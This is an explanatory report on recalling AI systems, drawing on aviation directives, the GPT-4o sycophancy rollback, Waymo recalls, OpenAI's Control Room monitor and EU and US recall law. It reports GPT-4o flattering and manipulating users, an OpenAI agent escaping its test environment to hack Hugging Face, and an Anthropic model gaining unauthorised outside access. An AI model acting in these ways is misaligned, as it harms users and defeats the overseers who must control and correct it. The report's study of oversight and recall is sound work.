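In aviation, the country that approved an aircraft's design, known as the state of design, remains responsible for that design while the aircraft is in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has this responsibility for Airbus aircraft on behalf of EU countries, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has it for Boeing. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, countries recognise each other's airworthiness certificates as long as the requirements behind them meet international minimum standards.

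When EASA finds an unsafe condition in an Airbus model, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction that tells operators what to fix and by when. It sends the directive to the countries where that model is registered. An annex to the convention requires each country to adopt the directive or to assess the problem and take appropriate action of its own. Countries must also ensure that reports of serious faults reach the company responsible for the design, much as parties to the vehicle type-approval treaty report faulty products to the authority that approved them.

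The directive binds the airline directly once a country has adopted it. An airline can't legally fly the aircraft if it ignores the directive, so it has a strong reason to finish the work and keep records proving it did.

### The Airbus A320 in November 2025

The A320 case shows how quickly this system can work when a fix is ready.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October, 17:48 UTC | A JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down |
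| 31 October | US investigators formally opened an investigation |
| 28 November, 16:11 UTC | Airbus signed an alert telling airlines to replace a version of the flight-control software |
| 28 November, later | EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives |
| 29 November | India's regulator issued its own order |
| 29 November, 23:59 UTC | The European directive took effect |
| 1 December | Fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix |

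The JetBlue flight lost only about 100 feet of altitude and landed safely in Tampa, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces US accident records. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, states that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

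The suspected component was the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the surfaces that make the aircraft climb, descend and roll. Investigators sent the computers to their manufacturer, Thales, in France and attended the examination. *Single Event Upset*, an article by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, recounts that Airbus tested possible explanations in a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except radiation flipping a bit in the computer's memory.

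The weakness was in version L104 of the computer's software. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move on their own and put more stress on the aircraft than its structure could take. Airbus' alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), told airlines to go back to an earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. Mechanics could upload the old software on some aircraft but had to swap the computers on others. Airbus estimated three hours of labour per aircraft and asked airlines to report within a week of finishing.

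EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made the change compulsory. Airlines had until just before midnight UTC on Saturday to make it, almost 32 hours after Airbus signed its alert. After that, an unfixed aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA issued the directive without its full consultation process, even though it described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

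#### Adoption abroad

EASA notified the FAA under a bilateral agreement, and the FAA issued its own emergency directive the same day. According to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the American directive mostly requires airlines to comply with the European one. But it took effect as soon as an airline received it, whereas European airlines could keep flying an affected aircraft until Saturday's deadline. The American directive covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 needed the fix.

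American Airlines had begun work as soon as it heard from Airbus. By early Saturday morning, only four of the 209 aircraft it had scheduled for overnight work remained to be fixed, according to AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025). India's order covered 338 aircraft, and The New Indian's *India grounds 338 Airbus aircraft for urgent safety upgrade* reported that airlines had already fixed 270 of them. AirAsia finished within 24 hours of receiving the European directive, according to TTR Weekly's *Asian airlines complete A320 software upgrades* (2025).

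Passengers bore some of the burden through cancelled flights. Jetstar, which had 34 affected aircraft in its fleet of 86 A320s, cancelled about 90 flights, and Air New Zealand cancelled 27, according to CAPA's *South Pacific airlines report impacts from A320 Family ELAC software issue* (2025).

Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) cites people familiar with the matter who expected about 1,000 older jets to need new hardware and a longer grounding. On Monday, Airbus (2025) said that fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft had yet to be modified. Either fewer jets needed new hardware than those people expected, or the hardware was replaced faster than they expected.

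#### What remained uncertain

Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, but SIDC points out that no solar particle storm was in progress on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from elsewhere more likely. The US investigation was still open in May 2026, when Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suggested that L104 might have added a function without enough cross-checking, but called this a guess. Airlines didn't need to know the cause in November, because the earlier software was not vulnerable in the same way.

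The recall was fast, but the diagnosis took 29 days, during which airlines kept flying thousands of aircraft with the vulnerable software. An earlier grounding would have been hard to justify after one brief incident with many possible explanations, but if a second, worse incident had happened in mid-November, the delay would look harder to defend.

EASA skipped consultation at first, but published a proposed replacement for comment in April 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, keeps the original requirements, clarifies which computers they cover and also accepts newer software that is free of the fault.

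### The Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019

The directive system relies on the state of design to act against its own manufacturer when necessary. In March 2019, much of the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the United States, its state of design, to do so.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. In November the FAA issued an emergency directive that added pilot instructions to the flight manual, and it left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis in December, which became public only a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

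On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people. On 11 March China and Indonesia ordered their airlines to stop flying the aircraft, while the FAA told other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA suspended flights on 12 March. Canada followed on the morning of 13 March, and the United States grounded the aircraft that afternoon, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that suggested a link to the Lion Air 737 MAX crash of October 2018.

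Foreign regulators could do this because every country controls its own airspace and the aircraft on its own register. They had very little evidence when they acted. China's caution turned out to be right, but at the time it knew only that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months, not that the same software had caused both crashes.

Regulators lifted their bans at different times. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, and Brazil followed within about a week. Canada, Britain and the EU waited until January 2021, Australia until February and India until August. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023, nearly four years after the grounding. Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay, since relations between China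 and the United States had deteriorated badly in the meantime.

#### Trust in the certifying state

Before the accidents, other authorities usually accepted the FAA's judgement of a Boeing design after a limited review of their own. In October 2019 a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the FAA had not known enough about how MCAS worked. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing had not fully described the software to the agency.

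EASA responded by doing its own review of the redesigned aircraft, including systems that it would previously have left to the FAA. Europe and Canada also set some of their own conditions, such as letting pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA had not included in its procedures. EASA has since looked more closely at other new American designs, and manufacturers now have to satisfy two demanding regulators, whereas the FAA used to do most of the reviewing.

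Trust in directives seems to have survived better. In 2025 the FAA adopted a European directive almost word for word within hours, and regulators in Asia relied on it too. They could judge the directive by what it required, which was an easy return to software they already knew. To accept the FAA's assurance in March 2019, other regulators would have had to trust the agency that had approved the aircraft when it said the aircraft was safe after two crashes.

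### Why the A320 fix was so fast

Airbus knew which aircraft had the affected software, and the authorities could identify each aircraft's operator. The FAA could send its directive to every known owner and operator in the United States. A toy maker usually does not know who bought its dolls. Medicine companies can use batch numbers to trace a drug to a pharmacy, but often not to the patient.

The availability of earlier software probably mattered even more. Airlines had already flown with L103+, so nobody had to write or certify new code over the weekend. Boeing had no earlier version to offer in 2019, because the 737 MAX had entered service with MCAS. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service, far fewer than the affected A320s, but they stayed on the ground for at least 20 months while Boeing redesigned the software and regulators examined it. But users who go back to an older version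 lose whatever the newer one added, and the older version can have faults of its own.

The fix was also cheap. The FAA estimated labour at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for all US operators, though it had no figures for parts. Cancelled flights cost airlines far more, but the disruption lasted only a few days. EASA could therefore act on an unproven cause without doing much damage if that cause turned out to be wrong.

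With EASA in the lead, other regulators didn't have to repeat the investigation or draft their own technical instructions. A lead authority helps only if it is willing to act and other countries trust it. In March 2019, the FAA was slower to ground the Boeing 737 MAX than the authorities that normally followed it, so it was useful that they could act without its consent. No treaty gives any government the role for AI models that EASA played. A company that discovered a dangerous fault in a hosted model might know who its business customers are and still have the previous version, but it would have to deal with each country's regulator separately.

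## What does recalling an AI system involve in practice?

Mechanics had to work on each aircraft to fix the A320. Recalling an AI system can be much easier than that or close to impossible, depending on who holds copies of it.

| Where the model runs | Who can act | How fast | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | The developer | About a day to replace it, less to switch it off | Output that users have saved or acted on |
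| A cloud company's servers | The cloud company, usually at the developer's request | Hours to days | Copies in regions or customer accounts that someone overlooked |
| Another firm's product | The product's maker, and the developer if the product uses its servers | Hours if the product is online, months if engineers must visit | Products that nobody updates |
| A user's phone or laptop | The maker of the device, operating system or app | Days to weeks | Devices that stay offline or refuse updates |
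| A robot or vehicle | The fleet's operator, or the maker if owners cooperate | The same day for limits on use, weeks for new software | The fault itself, if the fix doesn't work |
| Open-weight copies | Whoever has each copy | No predictable time | Most private copies |

The times for developers' own servers and for vehicles come from documented cases. The others are estimates.

### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

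In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded from early use that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

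OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update was about as easy as a recall gets, because the company controlled the servers and still had the old version. It took a day because OpenAI was switching models on a huge service and didn't want to break it. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts the number of active users at 500 million and quotes a Tuesday post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that free users had the old version back but paying users were still waiting. Switching GPT-4o off would presumably have been quicker, but would have left many people without the model they used.

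More of the delay came from noticing the problem, with over three days passing between the start of the release and the first countermeasure. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the update. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Restoring the old model also did not undo decisions people had already made on the new one's advice.

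### Responses short of a shutdown

The change to the system prompt was a partial measure that bought time for a complete one. The usual reference for planning such steps in advance is O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, although the paper itself points to a US Senate hearing earlier that year at which witnesses had discussed recalling dangerous models. It sets out what a developer can do to a hosted model after release:

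- **Limit users.** The developer can block particular accounts, or admit only customers on an approved list.
- **Limit scale.** It can cap the number of prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications that run on the model.
- **Limit functions.** It can filter dangerous answers, shorten the text the model can process at once, or stop customers from training it further.
- **Limit uses.** It can forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web and other software tools.
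- **Remove the model.** It can take the model off the market, cut power to the servers, or destroy the model altogether.

The right restriction depends on how the harm happens. Limiting the number of prompts slows down someone mass-producing disinformation, but it does little if a single answer contains the design of a pathogen. Blocking a user works only if the developer knows who the user is, and the developer may not know who uses its model through another company's app.

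O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what would trigger each step and who may order it. In one of their examples, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else to the previous generation of the model until it has a fix. They also think some steps should be automatic, because an attack may succeed before a manager reads the alert.

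Developers now routinely use some recall measures, such as banning accounts and filtering outputs. Anthropic added filters aimed at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI has gone further with its research models.

#### What the 35 seconds cover

In November 2026 OpenAI described a central system that tracks jobs running on its research computers and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

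*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops jobs. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of models in training, and can raise an alarm or pause a job itself. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are stored temporarily in a cache, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is back.

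This is a strong design for research, where an AI agent might run experiments for days without a person watching. But the 35 seconds don't apply to ChatGPT or to models that businesses use, because OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedure for taking models down. The 35 seconds also start only after a person or program has decided to stop the job, and in the GPT-4o case that decision took days. Stopping an agent's output also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending emails or changing files.

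### Copies that other companies run

Large developers also sell their models through cloud companies, and may be unable to shut off those copies themselves. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, has kept developers' models in accounts that Amazon runs and the developers can't enter. A bank in Frankfurt that uses a model through a cloud company may therefore still have it after the developer withdraws it from its own website. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of every company that holds a copy, and to write the right to restrict or withdraw a model into their contracts. Developers should do both before an emergency, when they might otherwise discover that a contract guarantees a customer another six months of access.

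How easily a model inside another firm's product can be recalled depends on how that firm built it in. For example, a medical scanner might use a model to mark suspicious shadows on X-rays. If the scanner sends each image to the model developer's servers, the developer can shut off the model immediately, but the hospital then loses the feature and the scanner's maker has no say. If the scanner contains its own copy of the model, only the maker can replace it. If the maker has trained that copy further on its own images, it has to repeat the training and testing with the developer's corrected model before installing it.

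Phones and laptops get updates when they connect to the internet, so a recall reaches most of them within weeks but never all. Samsung had this problem with the Galaxy Note 7, a phone whose battery could catch fire. In December 2016, when American owners had returned more than 90% of the phones, Samsung prepared an update that would stop the rest from charging. Verizon, one of the networks that had to deliver the update, at first refused because it could leave people without a working phone in an emergency. Removing a faulty AI model from a phone would be less drastic, because the phone would still work. But the recall could still depend on a company that didn't cause the fault and has its own customers to consider.

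### Waymo's recalls of 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, filed at least four recalls in 2026. It had no finished fix for three of them when it filed.

| Fault | Vehicles | First measure | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into floodwater on faster roads (May) | 3,791 | Kept cars away from roads at risk | Not ready at filing |
| Entering freeway construction zones (June) | 3,871 | Restricted freeway driving | Not ready at filing; installed 16–29 June |
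| Driving in closed freeway lanes (November) | 4,488 | Stopped freeway trips | Not ready at filing |
| Failing to stay stopped for police directing traffic (November) | 4,488 | Updated the software | Finished on 6 November, before filing |

Waymo's flood recall shows how a recall can work without a fix. On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars off higher-speed roads that might flood. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, by which time every affected car had the restriction. Waymo did what *Deployment corrections* calls limiting uses, and left the rest of the service running.

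Waymo could act this fast because it owned every car and knew which software each one had. It didn't need to write to owners or dealers. A company that had sold 4,000 household robots would have to find the buyers and persuade them to connect the robots to the internet. Physical machines also need a safe way to stop, because cutting off a taxi's driving software at full speed could cause a crash.

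The construction-zone recall is less reassuring. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), amended in July, describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

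Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. According to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026), the company filed both recalls on Thursday 19 November and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

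An earlier recall raises the same doubt about whether a fix has worked. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all affected cars had received an update to stop them from driving off while a school bus still had its red lights flashing. In November 2026 the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into that update. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, it did so because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update.

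Waymo scored 100% on the usual measure of a recall, the share of products that got the remedy. That measure works for a faulty bolt, because replacing the bolt removes the fault. But a company that changes driving software can test the situations it has thought of and still miss others that give the software slightly different input. A regulator therefore has to keep counting incidents after the recall is complete. American rules provide for some of this. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo about the flood recall, requires an amended report describing the final remedy, then about five years of status reports, eight quarterly and three annual.

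### What happens to people who depend on the model

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anyone had built anything on either model by then. They expect companies to hesitate more as customers come to depend on a model, and removing the model can harm those customers, as can its faults.

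Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to pick out urgent referral letters. If the model stops overnight, the hospital may no longer have enough staff to read every letter, and a patient with a suspected tumour could wait a week longer than she should. A company's security team might use the same model to sort through thousands of alarms a day. If the team loses the model, attackers who use a different one are unaffected, and they may learn from the news that many defenders are working by hand. Customers abroad suddenly lost a model in this way when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in 2026.

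Fallbacks reduce the harm if customers have prepared them. The hospital could switch to an earlier version, a competitor's model, simpler software or people. But the earlier version may share the fault, and in one scenario in *Deployment corrections* the developer refuses to bring back older models until it has checked them. A competitor's model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the hospital has to test it beforehand, and the competitor may not have enough servers if everyone switches at once. People get slower at work they no longer do. *Deployment corrections* acknowledges that, for some tasks, it would be safer to rely less on AI in the first place than to count on a fallback.

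The developer could also keep the model running for hospitals and cut off everyone else. This works when the danger comes from malicious users, but not when the model itself behaves dangerously. It also gives attackers a reason to steal hospital accounts. In another of the paper's scenarios, the company rejects a list of approved accounts because attackers could break into them.

Notice periods suit planned retirements better than emergencies. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users none when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, and after complaints it restored the old model to paying users within days. In an emergency, 60 days' notice would give criminals more time to misuse the model. But a developer may be able to remove the dangerous function at once and leave the rest running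 for a day or two while hospitals switch over. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting customers in order of how badly they could be hurt, from safety-critical users to individual subscribers. They also suggest exempting emergencies from contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service, so that a developer doesn't put a dangerous model back online to avoid paying compensation.

### How another state could check

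Suppose an American developer tells the Japanese government that it has withdrawn a faulty model worldwide. Japan would want to know whether the old model has stopped running and whether its replacement is any better. Japan can test the replacement like any other model, but it is harder to show that the old one has stopped running.

Japan first needs to know exactly which model to look for. By the time of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had released five major updates of GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name. A register could identify each version by a hash, a code computed from the model's parameters that changes if any parameter is altered. But OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt altered the model's behaviour without changing its parameters, so the register would also have to record the prompt and the filters.

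The developer's logs could show which version answered each request and when the old version last answered one. Since the developer writes these logs itself, Japan could test them by sending a few hundred requests from ordinary accounts and asking to see the matching entries. If some are missing or list the wrong version, the logs aren't reliable. A cloud company's records could show that the servers assigned to the model had stopped, but might not show which model a customer was running. These records would be more independent than the developer's logs, unless the developer owns the data centre.

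Some recent AI chips can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, a technique called hardware attestation. Japan could use this to prove that a particular server now runs the replacement, but to prove that no other server runs the old model, it would need a complete list of the developer's chips and a signed statement from each one.

Japan could also test the service from outside, using prompts that the two versions tend to answer differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin used statistical tests of this kind in 2024 on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them didn't match the models Meta had released, so outsiders can detect substitutions without a company's help. If 1% of requests still reached the old model and every answer revealed its version, about 300 requests would give Japan a 95% chance of detecting the old model at least once. It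 would need more than that, because single answers are seldom so revealing. Japan would also have to send the prompts from several countries and accounts, through cloud companies as well as the developer, in case the company treated inspectors differently from customers, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran differently when their software recognised an emissions test.

Together, a register, spot checks on logs and outside probing could give good evidence that a company no longer offers a model to the public. The company could still keep a secret copy on its own computers, but that copy would pose much less danger to a Japanese hospital than a publicly available one.

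### Why open-weight copies escape

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published an open-weight model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day because the team had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the model put copies back online, as the licence allowed, so Microsoft couldn't recall it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions they propose are "largely unenforceable" on them.

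Both the restrictions and the checks fail for a private copy, which leaves no entries in the developer's logs. If the copy runs on the owner's own computer, there are no cloud records, and nobody else can send it test prompts. The owner can also compress the model or train it further, which changes its hash, and enough further training can change the answers a tester would use to recognise it. Attestation works only on machines whose owners agree to report.

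Open copies of one model can force the recall of another that is hosted. *Deployment corrections* describes a scenario in which attackers use a leaked model to write jailbreaks for a stronger hosted one. The company can't disable the leaked copies or fix the vulnerabilities fast enough, so it shuts down the hosted model for everyone.

How well partial measures work depends on whether users want the fault fixed. A clinic whose open model misreads scans will want a corrected version. The developer can publish one with a clear warning, and websites that host models can pass the warning to people who have built on the old version. This resembles a recall of ordinary software and should work fairly well for users who are paying attention, but a criminal who uses a model to write malicious code will ignore the warning.

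Governments and companies can only make the model harder for such people to get and run. Hosting sites can delete the file and the modified versions they recognise, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. Refusal by cloud companies matters most for the largest models, which need more computing power than most people own, but it becomes less effective as others compress the model and hardware gets cheaper. Once copies are widespread, it may be more useful to protect what the model could be used to attack. Software companies can fix the flaws it can find, and companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

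## Who can order an AI system out of use, and how far does the order reach?

OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew their models without being ordered to. If a company refuses to withdraw a model, a government needs a law that lets it order the withdrawal and the power to make the company comply. The EU has the most detailed law on this, but the United States has more power to make companies comply because most of them are there.

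### How the EU removes an AI system

National authorities supervise most AI systems in the EU, but only the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

Suppose an American company sells European call centres software that infers from employees' voices whether they are angry or bored. The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. A trade union in Rotterdam complains, and the Dutch authority follows the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 79*, with the last step coming from Article 81.

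| Step | Legal limit | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The authority has reason to suspect a risk and evaluates the software | None | From 1 February 2027 |
| It finds a breach and orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the software | "Without undue delay" | 1 March |
| The company must comply | 15 working days at most, or less if the authority wishes | 22 March |
| The company does nothing, so the authority bans the software in the Netherlands and notifies the Commission and the other member states | "Without undue delay" | 23 March |
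| Other authorities or the Commission may object | 30 days for a banned practice, otherwise three months | 22 April |
| If anyone objects, the Commission decides | 60 days after the notice for a banned practice, otherwise six months | 22 May |

If nobody objects, the Dutch ban counts as justified and authorities throughout the EU must restrict the software. The same happens if the Commission upholds the ban. If the Commission rejects it, the Netherlands must lift it. One national authority can therefore start a process that removes a system from 27 countries. Even before other authorities act, the company must correct the software everywhere it has supplied it in the EU.

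The procedure is slow when states disagree. If the breach did not involve a banned practice, the Commission would have until 23 September to decide, nearly seven months after the Dutch finding. The Dutch ban would apply in the meantime, and other authorities could impose their own. Under the EU's general law on market surveillance, which also covers AI systems, a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, but the authority can act sooner in an emergency.

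Under Article 80, an authority can overrule a provider that has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous, so passing a conformity assessment doesn't protect a system from removal. Article 83 covers paperwork failures, such as a missing registration or missing technical documentation. If the provider doesn't fix them, the authority can have the system recalled even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

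#### What authorities can already enforce

The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, but an authority can use it only if the system breaks a rule already in force. The copy of Article 79 on ai-act-law.eu lists the grounds that a notice to other states must identify: a banned practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a flaw in the technical standards, or a breach of the transparency rules. The bans and most of the transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, already apply. The high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so authorities can make almost no use of Articles 80, 82 and 83 until then.

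The Dutch authority could therefore act against the emotion software now, but it couldn't use the AI Act to recall hiring software that makes frequent mistakes. For a faulty AI model in a medical scanner, it would have to rely on medical device law.

Some countries may not be ready to use even the parts in force. Member states had to name their authorities and contact points by August 2025, but Marcelin found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026.

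### The EU's power over general-purpose models

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission says its AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance. If those fail, the Office can formally request information.

The next step is an evaluation under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the company's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model and its source code.

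Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get the model's weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. Britain's institute has no right to any of this.

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

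Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A recall is much harsher, yet the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores its request up to 3% of global turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. But the Act doesn't let the Commission switch off anyone's servers, so a rich company could in theory pay the fine and keep the model running.

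In an emergency, the Commission can act before it has finished investigating. Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to, for example, health or safety. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the provider appears to have broken the Act. A company might challenge this power in court, because Article 93 of the Act mentions only requests.

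#### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

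*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI Office was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and that formal proceedings could open that month. The Commission doesn't appear to have asked any company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. If the companies successfully argue that this exemption applies, the Commission could recall a model that European customers use but might have no power over a more dangerous one still in a laboratory in California.

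### The United States: strong powers over some products

American regulators can recall AI when it is part of certain products. The vehicle safety agency, NHTSA, can order a carmaker to fix a safety defect, including one in software. The Food and Drug Administration can order a company to stop distributing a medical device, and then to recall it, if the device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. Software sold to diagnose disease can count as a device.

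No US federal law gives an agency a general power to recall an AI model because it is unsafe. The Federal Trade Commission comes closest, through consumer protection law. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company, required the company to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. But that case was about how the company obtained and used the photos, so it would be a poor precedent for stopping a model that helps people attack hospitals.

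State laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois don't give anyone the power to suspend a model. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines if a developer breaks the law's rules on publishing or reporting. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A state could still ask a court to stop a dangerous model under more general laws, but it would have to persuade the court that those laws apply.

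#### Three proposals for a federal power

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same month, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power and require large developers to keep the ability to shut their models down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

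The third proposal is a discussion draft that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and Politico published on 16 October. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

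The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophe in much the same way. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the Act differs mainly in who decides and when.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Before the evidence is complete | A provisional order for up to 45 days | The department must first persuade the court |
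| Afterwards | A final order for 90 days, renewable only on a new finding | The court's order applies |
| How the developer can object | At a fast hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, then in court | In court, before any order |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the model could be off while the two sides argue, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would stay on until the court ruled. Courts can rule within days in other emergencies, but the department would need persuasive evidence by then. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public.

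Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports critics' objections to Anthropic's draft bill. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He also thinks the draft would make court orders against models harder to get than they are now, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim adds that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. But he prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control.

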